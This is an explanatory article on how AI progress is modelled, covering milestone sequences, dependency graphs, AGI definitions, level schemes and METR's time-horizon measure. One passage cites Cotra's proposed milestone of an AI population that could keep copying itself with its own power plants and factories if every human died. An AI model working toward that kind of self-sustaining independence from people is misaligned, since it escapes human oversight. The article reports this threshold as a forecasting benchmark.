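# Models of AI progress: milestone sequences and interdependent task structures

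## Two ways to model progress toward general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI systems that match people across most kinds of mental work, rather than in one field such as chess or translation. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when such systems will arrive. Every forecast rests on a model of progress, which is a set of assumptions about the order in which AI systems acquire abilities and how one advance affects the next. One model is the milestone sequence, which puts all achievements in a single fixed order, so a forecaster needs to know only how far the best systems have come and how fast they are moving. The other is the dependency structure, in which some capabilities require others but many pairs have no fixed order, so progress can occur along several branches at once.

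### Tasks, capabilities and milestones

A *task* is a piece of work with a start, an end and a test of success. For example, checking a small bakery's March bank statement against its ledger starts with two documents and ends when the bookkeeper has explained every difference between them. Matching invoices to deliveries and checking expense claims against receipts call for much the same abilities. Together, the three tasks form a *task family*, a group in which success on one member predicts success on the others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a similar idea, the "task domain", which is a set of related tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as playing board games.

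A *capability* is what a system must be able to do to succeed across a task family, in this case to compare two sets of records and find where they disagree. Observers have to infer a capability from finished work, and the inference can be wrong. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how practitioners use very long context windows (the text a model can take in at one time) to compensate for a model's inability to store new memories. For example, a system that rereads the bakery's whole ledger every month may get the accounts right without remembering anything about the bakery.

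What counts as the system also matters. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a financial analysis report that no single AI agent could produce but that several agents with complementary skills could produce together. The group would then have a capability that no member has. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend evaluating a system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence an evaluator credits to a model then depends partly on the software around it.

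A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, such as two hundred old bank statements and ledgers with known discrepancies. A *milestone* is a stated AI achievement that someone can check has occurred, such as "an AI system closes a year of a small firm's accounts with no more errors than a qualified bookkeeper". A benchmark score becomes a milestone only once someone sets a target score. An *occupation* is a bundle of tasks grouped under one job title in labour statistics. A bakery's bookkeeper also runs the payroll, calls suppliers about missing invoices and tells the owner that flour has become too expensive, so a system could reach the milestone without doing a large part of the bookkeeper's job.

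### The two models stated exactly

Four capabilities from the same example are reading financial documents (R), matching records (M), holding a telephone conversation (P) and closing the month's accounts without help (C). The milestone for each is the first time any AI system shows it.

A milestone sequence puts the four in a line, for example R → M → P → C, where the arrow means "arrives before". This gives every pair an order, including pairs with no obvious connection, such as matching records and talking on the telephone.

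A *dependency graph* is a diagram in which arrows run from each capability to the capabilities that need it. For example, closing the accounts (C) requires matching records (M), which requires reading (R), so R → M → C. Closing the accounts also requires using the telephone (P), because there are always missing invoices to ask about, so P → C. No arrow connects using the telephone to reading or matching.

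The dependency structure is a *partial order*, where *a* < *b* means "*a* comes before *b*". A (strict) partial order meets two conditions: nothing comes before itself, and if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*. Together they rule out circles, since *a* < *b* and *b* < *a* would put *a* before itself. A *linear order* is a partial order that also meets a third condition, that for any two different items either *a* < *b* or *b* < *a*. The milestone sequence is therefore the special case of a dependency structure in which the needs form a single chain. However, the order in which tasks arrive does not show which tasks need which. If closing the accounts needs matching, then matching cannot arrive later, but matching may also arrive before telephone conversation even if telephone conversation does not need it.

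The sequence is a stronger claim than the dependency structure. It fixes the order of all six pairs of milestones, while the dependency structure fixes four (R before M, R before C, M before C, P before C) and leaves two open. Ignoring ties, four milestones can arrive in 24 orders. The sequence allows one of them, and the dependency structure allows three, since the telephone may come first, second or third. If it comes first, the sequence is wrong, but the dependency structure can still be right. A dependency structure with no arrows would be consistent with every order, so it would be useless to a forecaster.

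A list of past achievements in order of date will look like a milestone sequence even if nothing forced that order, and the same will be true of the four milestones once each has a date. Telling a necessary order from an accidental one takes other evidence, such as several separate histories to compare, or experiments that withhold one capability and look for the effect on another.

The models also differ in how they pass on a delay or a breakthrough. In a sequence, each milestone arrives some interval *d* after the one before it. In a dependency structure with strict needs, a capability has to wait for the last of its requirements, so that for closing the accounts

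*t*(C) = max{*t*(M), *t*(P)} + *d*(C).

Where each capability has only one immediate requirement, as in a chain, the maximum has a single term and the rule reduces to that of the sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that reading arrives in year 0, matching in year 2, the telephone in year 5 and closing the accounts in year 6. Both models can reproduce these dates, but they can still disagree about what would change them. If a breakthrough halves the time from reading to matching, the sequence R → M → P → C predicts that everything from matching onward will arrive a year earlier, with closing the accounts in year 5. The dependency structure still puts closing the accounts in year 6, because it must wait for the telephone in year 5.

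Both models appear in current work. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report on an AI model of that name, describes a task-construction method that represents the capabilities each task needs as points joined by prerequisite links, which may form a sequence, branch or converge. These diagrams show what a single task requires, not the order in which the whole field acquires abilities. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) instead ranks five capabilities, from tool use up to common-sense reasoning, based on where AI models failed, but notes that the five can overlap, reinforce each other and develop in parallel. Neither model of progress, as it stands, can represent mutual reinforcement, because arrows from planning to adaptability and back would form a cycle, which even a partial order forbids.

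### Four definitions of the target

Both models need an end point, and the choice of end point determines much of what goes on the roadmap, the organised list of milestones that researchers use to plan, monitor or forecast progress. In the monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into four families, based on breadth of tasks, the ability to learn new tasks, a set of capabilities, or a unifying mechanism. Kriuk finds none of them satisfactory alone and argues that adaptivity should be the next goal of AI research, but the classification is useful even to readers who reject that goal.

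The definition by breadth is the most familiar. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, take AGI to mean primarily systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the target in large expert surveys, goes further: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (An older survey by Müller and Bostrom used the same label for machines that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar.)

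A roadmap to breadth lists tasks or occupations and measures progress as the share that machines can do. Anyone can check the entries, but the list has no natural end. Kriuk also objects that a very large collection of narrow skills could cover nearly all of it without amounting to what people meant by general intelligence. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with machines that act in the physical world, adds that the number of task names is a poor measure of range. For example, checking the March statement and checking the April statement have different names but require the same ability.

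The roadmap looks quite different if the target is learning. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to replace the goal of AGI with a system that can adapt to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of competences, because they consider the space of possible skills practically endless. They propose research on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and on world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions and so plan. A milestone on this roadmap might be learning to run a payroll from a given number of examples.

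Speed of learning is easier to measure than competence at everything, but someone must still choose the tasks to be learned, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not say how to decide which tasks have value. Kriuk notes that it is also unclear whether a system learns when a user merely gives it instructions and examples, or only when its developers retrain it. Breadth and learning need separate measures. *Physical AI* treats a large but fixed repertoire as weak evidence of adaptability, and fast learning within one narrow task family as weak evidence of breadth.

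Defining AGI by a set of capabilities produces a profile of a system's strengths and gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and weight each at 10%. On this scale GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues, in work at Google DeepMind, also list ten abilities, but they would compare a system with a sample of adults on each and report the profile rather than a total.

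Both lists include reasoning and memory. The earlier one also has separate entries for mathematics, reading and writing, and speed, while the later one has separate entries for attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Such different results from two serious attempts five months apart somewhat support Kriuk's complaint that lists of this sort are never complete. Both groups also stress that the abilities work together, but a profile alone does not show how.

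The last family defines AGI by a single mechanism that would produce all the visible capabilities, such as a universal method of inference or a learner that improves itself. A roadmap of this kind could be very short, since developers would build the mechanism, show that it works, and expect the skills as by-products. Kriuk considers such definitions attractive in theory but fragile in practice, because the proposed mechanisms are often impossible to compute or verify. Goldfeder and colleagues are interested in world models but reject the idea that any one architecture will be the final one.

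A forecast must also specify which stage of a capability's arrival it predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it) from when ordinary products use it and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

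### Where the models can disagree

Four questions bring out the difference between the models, and evidence can bear on each of them.

In a strict sequence, a later milestone cannot arrive before an earlier one, so a single clear reversal refutes the proposed order. This test works only if the order was fixed in advance, because otherwise it can be redrawn to fit the dates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI might master calculus before it learns to drive. That would be a reversal for a forecaster who had put driving first, but not for one who had left the two unordered. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave such pairs unordered, and say that an AI able to run a sophisticated cyber campaign against an energy grid may come before or after AGI.

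*Does improving one capability speed another?* An arrow in a dependency graph shows that one capability requires another. Matching records, for example, requires some reading ability, but the arrow doesn't show whether reading better than that minimum would make matching arrive sooner. It could even delay it. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and do harm when they compete for a model's capacity. A sequence with one overall speed can't represent either effect.

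If scores in different areas rise together, statisticians will find a general factor, one dimension that accounts for much of the difference in scores between AI systems. A single number could then summarize much of a system's performance. This would make a single line of progress more plausible, but it wouldn't prove that one capability needs another. For example, larger training runs might improve document reading and telephone conversation at the same time, though neither depends on the other.

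In a sequence, a delay at one milestone delays everything after it, whereas in a dependency structure it delays only what needs the missing capability. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the view that one weak capability holds back the whole system. They compare a mind to an engine constrained by its weakest parts, and argue that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would still be badly impaired. Burnell and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a system with a significant weakness in one faculty is likely to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can perform. How much useful work such a system can still do depends on how many tasks need the faculty it lacks and whether it can work around the gap.

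## Milestones arranged in stages and levels

Milestone sequences are usually published as short lists of numbered stages or levels. Their designers choose what to grade, set the thresholds between steps, and give a rule for placing a system on the list. The choice of what to grade determines how much the list predicts. Some lists grade a single quantity, such as the percentage of skilled adults whom a system outperforms. A system that outperforms 90% of them also outperforms 50%, so on the same tasks it cannot reach the higher level before the lower one. This order is true by definition, and almost any course of events would fit it. Other lists put a different ability at each step, such as conversation first and independent action later, so their order is a prediction that can turn out to be false.

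### Grading performance and generality

The best-known scheme based on graded quantities comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by both *performance*, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality*, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. The scheme is modelled on the standard levels of driving automation. The systems it places in these levels include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the game-playing programs Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go).

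| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Crowd-work platforms |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
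| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level depends on how well it does on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging on most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore rated them Emerging overall.

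The grid as a whole is a partial order. AlphaFold is superhuman at one task and the ChatGPT of 2023 was passable at many, and neither kind of system has to come before the other. The levels in the general column are ordered, but a system at one level also meets the criteria for those below it, so the column is compatible with slow progress, fast progress or a jump over two levels in a year. Morris and colleagues expect the pace to be uneven, and think that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level sooner. The levels do not specify the order in which a system acquires particular skills, but Morris and colleagues warn that this order could matter for safety, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning might be a dangerous combination.

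*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality more finely. Its scale has a null value followed by five levels: a single task (G.1), roughly one family of tasks (G.2), several families that require different abilities (G.3), most areas of human cognitive work (G.4) and all such areas (G.5). A system's profile combines its generality grade with grades for autonomy (how far it works without human oversight), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

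| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

One system ranks above another without qualification only if it is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. Only three of the six possible pairs meet that condition. Claude ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. Waymo also outranks ChatGPT-3.5 in everything except generality, so neither ranks above the other overall. Ranking all four systems on a single scale would require deciding how much autonomy offsets a step of generality, and the profiles don't specify this.

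### Giving each stage a different ability

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a list of five levels that did not measure any single quantity. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), following a report by Bloomberg, lists them as conversational chatbots, reasoners with human-level problem-solving, agents that can take actions, innovators that can aid in invention, and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, an agent in this sense could act for several days at a time. OpenAI placed itself on the first level but close to the second, where a system can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools.

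A higher level does not necessarily include the ones below it. The definition of an innovator does not include being an agent, and a small bakery is an organization that can run without anyone of doctoral ability. The order was therefore a prediction about how the technology would develop. Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI, the company's founding goal, was not on the list. Readers could not tell whether it belonged at the fourth level, the fifth or an unlisted sixth.

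OpenAI's more recent milestones concern AI research alone. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These two milestones are closer to a nested scale than the 2024 list was, because a system that could do a researcher's job could presumably also do an intern's.

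The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has a longer chain of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which stands for the full automation of coding. Later milestones include a superhuman AI researcher and then superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the group uses time horizons (the length of coding task that AI systems can complete) to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need. The next step is to automate research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Once AI has better taste than any human researcher, it speeds up the research that leads to superintelligence. Each milestone in the chain therefore helps to bring about the next.

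Forecasters revise these dates as evidence arrives. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly further. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years.

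### A hierarchy drawn from failures

All these schemes order their stages by someone's judgement of what should come next. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, which researchers at the data company Surge AI published in January 2026, instead bases its order on the mistakes AI models made on workplace tasks. The researchers built CoreCraft, a simulated online retailer of computer parts, with records of customers, employees, products, orders and support tickets. The models acted as customer support agents and used software tools to search, create and update the records.

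People with customer support experience wrote the 150 tasks. An easy task was to count the refunds made in July 2025. A harder one was to work out why the processor and motherboard in a customer's order were incompatible, and to suggest the cheapest fix. Every model received the same instructions and could use the tools without limit, and another language model graded the results against human-written rubrics. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 61% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro completed 27%, up from 4%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are dated, but the pattern of failures is still of interest.

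*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* sorts the failures into five levels:

1. *Tool use.* Asked for gold and platinum customers with urgent tickets, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID number.
2. *Planning.* To list the customers affected by a product recall, a model first had to look up the product's ID. Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium skipped this step and typed the product's name into the ID field.
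3. *Adaptability.* A search for the brand "Vortex Labs" found nothing, because the database spelled the name without a space. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max concluded that the shop did not carry the graphics cards in question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches.
4. *Groundedness*, or keeping to the facts of the situation. Kimi K2 Turbo had the current date, in September 2025, in its instructions, but looked up orders from August 2024 and presented them as orders from 2025.
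5. *Common-sense reasoning.* A customer asking for advice on a graphics card added that the name on her account should be set to Sarah Kim. GPT-5 tried to rename the account instead of using the name to find it.

Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, and stronger ones mostly at groundedness and common sense. The failures of models in between were spread across the levels. The researchers offer the hierarchy as an aid to diagnosis, not as a sequence that every model has to follow. They write that development is "not strictly linear" and note that even the strongest models sometimes misuse a basic tool. In one of their cases, a lower-level ability made up for a lapse at a higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for a customer under an email address it had invented, found nothing, and recovered by searching with other details.

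The pattern could also have a simpler explanation than dependence between capabilities, which is the order of steps in a support task. An agent must retrieve a ticket before it can interpret it, and the researchers observe that weak models rarely got far enough for common sense to be the main obstacle. Their failures would therefore cluster at tool use even if their common sense were excellent. Giving a weak model the retrieved ticket and asking only what the customer wants could help separate the two explanations. The researchers also left a count of failures at each level to future work, so the evidence for the clustering is their reading of the records.

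### The argument for stages

The case for forecasting with stages has four premises:

1. Each stage needs the one before it.
2. Forecasters know the order in advance.
3. Observers can recognise a stage when a system reaches it.
4. Forecasters can estimate the time between stages.

If all four hold, anyone who knows the present stage can roughly date every later one. A failure of the first does less damage than the other failures as long as the second holds, because the method can still work with an order that is reliable but not necessary.

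Some later stages in OpenAI's 2024 list don't seem to require the earlier ones. AlphaFold was predicting protein structures by 2021, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task. It surely aids invention, the fourth level, but it cannot hold a conversation, which is the first. Similarly, Waymo's car takes actions in city traffic but cannot reason at a doctoral level. A defender could reasonably reply that OpenAI had general-purpose systems in mind and that neither of these is one, but this gives up the claim that invention itself requires conversation. Even general-purpose systems don't seem to follow the order strictly. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours in OpenAI's research still needed human intervention. OpenAI's systems were therefore helping with research, as innovators should,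 before they could reliably work alone for a day, although agents are expected to do so for several days.

Self-driving cars show that the stages of a problem can depend on one another and still be impossible to list beforehand. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, traces the commercial race to a promising competition in 2007. Sixteen years later, driverless cars had covered millions of miles but were still not ready for general use. Engineers first had to keep a car in its lane. Only then could it travel far enough to encounter blowing rubbish, and it had to cope with rubbish before it could travel far enough to encounter fire crews. Nobody seems to have predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The stages did follow a real order, but a forecaster in 2007 would have seen only the first few and expected the work to finish too soon. The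 delay eventually ended, and by 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were grading Waymo's autonomy above that of the three other systems they profiled.

It is often hard to tell whether AI has reached a stage, even when people use the same definition. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met this definition. The researcher Ajeya Cotra replied in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it did not, since it could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. She proposed a more clear-cut milestone: a population of AI systems, with its own power plants, chip factories and robots, that could keep copying itself if every human died. She thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years, but still expected an ambiguous period in which people did a few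 jobs and nobody could tell whether they were replaceable.

The Automated Coder has a similar difficulty. The AI Futures Project counts the milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer. The preference also would not prove full automation. A bakery would probably rather lose its assistant than its oven, even though the oven does not do the assistant's work.

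Schemes that define each level by several properties make it hard to place a system that has only some of them. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) defines five levels for robots by their senses, humanlike cognition, response speed and range of tasks. It places the robots of 2025 between the first level (one task) and the second (tasks made of several simpler ones). The third level requires a full range of senses, some real-time response and the ability to do several kinds of task. A robot that reacted instantly and could cook and dance, but could not hear, would meet two of these requirements but would not fit well at any level.

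One remedy is to publish numerical thresholds beforehand. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system counts as self-improving only if, among other conditions, its capability per unit of resources rises for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. An auditor could check that, and a company would find it hard to fudge. But the choice of seven days is a judgment call, and a system that improved steadily for a week and then stalled would meet this condition, although most people would not call it self-improving.

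### Milestones that mislead

A system can also clearly reach a milestone without having the capability that the milestone was supposed to reveal. Chess is the standard example. *The AI Progress Paradox* recounts that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to master thinking in general before it could play chess, because the only chess players they knew of were people. Programmers then built good chess programs that searched through possible moves, and no flood of other intellectual achievements followed.

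The essay makes the same point about GPT-4, which did well on a school-leaving biology exam, apparently by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge. A person who passes such an exam can usually do other things, such as plan an experiment or remember last week's lesson, so examiners can rely on the result as a sign of those abilities without testing them. A machine that passes may lack them, so the same exam can be a poor test of AI.

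A series of real successes can overstate progress if the tasks are too similar. The essay discusses a chart on which AI systems had matched people at skills including handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and code generation. A new employee could do all of these tasks in the first five minutes, without knowing the firm or revising a draft. The tasks may therefore have belonged to something like one task family, in which case the chart showed one advance many times. The essay also concluded from this that larger language models were unlikely to take on extended, open-ended work. That conclusion has held up less well, since OpenAI now reports a system that does research tasks lasting several days, though under human direction.

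Milestones of the form "the first time an AI does *X*" are especially easy to meet by a fluke. In 1984, a publisher released a book credited to a computer program, Racter. It would have met the milestone of the first book by a machine, although it appealed to readers mostly because of the novelty of its author. A success rate on a random sample of ordinary work is a better milestone because one lucky result cannot satisfy it.

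### Forecasting the gaps

The AI Futures Project has published enough of its workings to show how uncertain the intervals are. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo's median had moved more than a year earlier. These revisions are large compared with the intervals themselves, though frequent revision is to the group's credit and does not show that any one forecast was careless.

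Much of the uncertainty comes from one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines this parameter. Changing it can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the time horizon is too loosely defined to settle the parameter's value, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research would narrow the range. Its own simpler model has no separate stage for research taste because it treats taste and software engineering as one skill. If the two do improve together, the interval between Automated Coder and superhuman researcher is partly a result of how the AI Futures Project defined the stages.

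Estimates of the step to superintelligence rely even more on judgement. With Lifland's parameters, the middle run of the model took five years to get from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own considered median was two years. He had reasons for expecting a faster finish than the model gave, but his figure is a judgement, not a calculated result. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a company target, and OpenAI will also decide whether it has met it. The date is better evidence of the company's plans than of how long the work will take.

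### Why people keep using stages

Stages are usually defended as an aid to communication more than to forecasting. Morris and colleagues point out that standard levels of driving automation made it possible to discuss policy and progress clearly, and they hope for the same with AGI. Their levels let people who define AGI differently see where they disagree. Someone who thought in 2023 that AGI already existed meant the Emerging level, while someone waiting for the machines described in OpenAI's charter meant the Exceptional level. The Surge AI hierarchy is useful in a similar way, since a developer whose model mixes up customer IDs needs different training data from one whose model misreads customers' intentions.

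Policy triggers can also work when milestones are only loosely ordered, because a rule of the form "if a system can do *X*, its developer must do *Y*" doesn't depend on what comes before *X*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need constant monitoring and a way to override it. Because each grade has its own safeguards, a regulator can apply them to Waymo without deciding whether Waymo is ahead of ChatGPT. An earlier example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, which matched containment measures to levels of dangerous capability and was modeled on laboratory biosafety levels.

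Stages give less reliable early warning when their order is loose. If a government plans to prepare for innovators once agents have arrived, it will be unprepared for a system that can invent but cannot be left to work alone for a day. Testing for each dangerous capability separately avoids this problem but takes more work.

Someone still has to decide when a trigger's stage has been reached, and the people best placed to do so may have a stake in the answer. Under the terms that Goldman described in 2024, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. The DeepMind levels have a milder form of the problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says they make it harder to shift the definition of AGI, because they set several thresholds instead of one. But it finds no set procedure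 for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and notes that both remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and declined to name a pass mark, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. Burnell and colleagues have since supplied a list of abilities to test, but a regulator who wanted to attach legal duties to "Competent AGI" would still have to choose the tasks, the pass mark and the rule for changing them.

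## Tasks ordered on one scale of difficulty

Published lists of stages have only a few steps, but a more demanding version of the milestone sequence covers every task. It places the difficulty of each task and the capability of each AI system on the same scale, so that milestones arrive in order of difficulty as the best systems improve. Two well-known measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, try to measure where the best systems are on such a scale and how fast they are moving up it.

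### A perfect scale and a broken one

The social scientist Louis Guttman described the ideal case in 1944. In a *Guttman scale*, anyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones. Suppose three AI systems try four of the bakery's bookkeeping tasks, ordered from easy to hard. A 1 is a pass and a 0 is a failure.

| System | Read a receipt | Match invoices | Telephone a supplier | Close the month | Score |
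|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

These results fit the scale, so anyone who knows that B scored 2 can fill in the rest of its row. We now replace C with D, a system built for telephone calls.

| System | Read a receipt | Match invoices | Telephone a supplier | Close the month | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
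| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A score of 2 now has two meanings. Swapping the columns doesn't help, because B can match invoices but not telephone, and the reverse is true of D. One way to measure the deviation from a Guttman scale is the share of entries that would have to change to restore the pattern. Here it is one in twelve, so the table is still 92% consistent with the scale despite containing a real exception.

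If every AI system fitted one Guttman scale, milestones could not arrive out of order. The first system to telephone suppliers, the harder task, would also be able to match invoices, so invoice matching would have arrived by then. But milestones can arrive in the expected order even if some systems don't fit the scale. One system could match invoices one year, and another could telephone suppliers the next year without being able to match invoices. Claiming that systems fit a Guttman scale is therefore a stronger claim than saying that milestones arrive in a certain order, and forecasters can test it on today's systems without waiting for the next milestone.

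### From certainty to a chance of success

Real results are rarely this tidy, partly because an AI system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual remedy is to predict a chance of success:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the system's capability, treated as a single number, *D* is the task's difficulty, and *a* sets the slope of the curve. The chance of success is 50% when capability equals difficulty. It approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and zero as capability drops below it. With a very steep slope, the curve becomes a step and the model reduces to the Guttman scale. A system will often fail an easy task and pass a harder one if the slope is shallow.

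This equation comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. They normally estimate both the candidates' abilities and the questions' difficulties from the answers. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, instead fixed the difficulties beforehand. They set the difficulty of a task to the logarithm of *t*, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's capability is then the logarithm of *h*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and the equation becomes

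*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* is the slope. The quantity *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work in human time, and says nothing about how long the machine spends on it, which is usually much less.

### How METR builds the time horizon

The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, took people between one and 30 seconds. Most of the others took between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. An eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

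METR then paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They had roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and were new to the project. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

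Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Where a task had a continuous score, METR set a pass mark meant to represent human performance. METR then used logistic regression to find the values of *h* and *b* that best matched each system's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family so that near-duplicates would not dominate.

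Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon had a roughly constant doubling time. They estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. If the trend continued, it would reach a working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. The method does not build in this trend, because it estimates the horizons without using release dates.

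### Working through Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. These two figures determine the slope. At 27 minutes *P* is 0.8, so

1 / 0.8 = 1 + (27/289)^*b*

(27/289)^*b* = 0.25

*b* = ln 0.25 / ln(27/289) ≈ 0.58

The fitted curve then gives a chance of success for a task of any length.

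| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.5, so the tasks are far from forming a Guttman scale. If attempts at different tasks were independent, the system would fail a given one-hour task and pass a given eight-hour task about 12% of the time. A manager could not safely hand over every job shorter than 4 hours 49 minutes to the system, because more than a quarter of one-hour attempts would fail.

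The formula can also produce a 99% horizon, of six or seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect system would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

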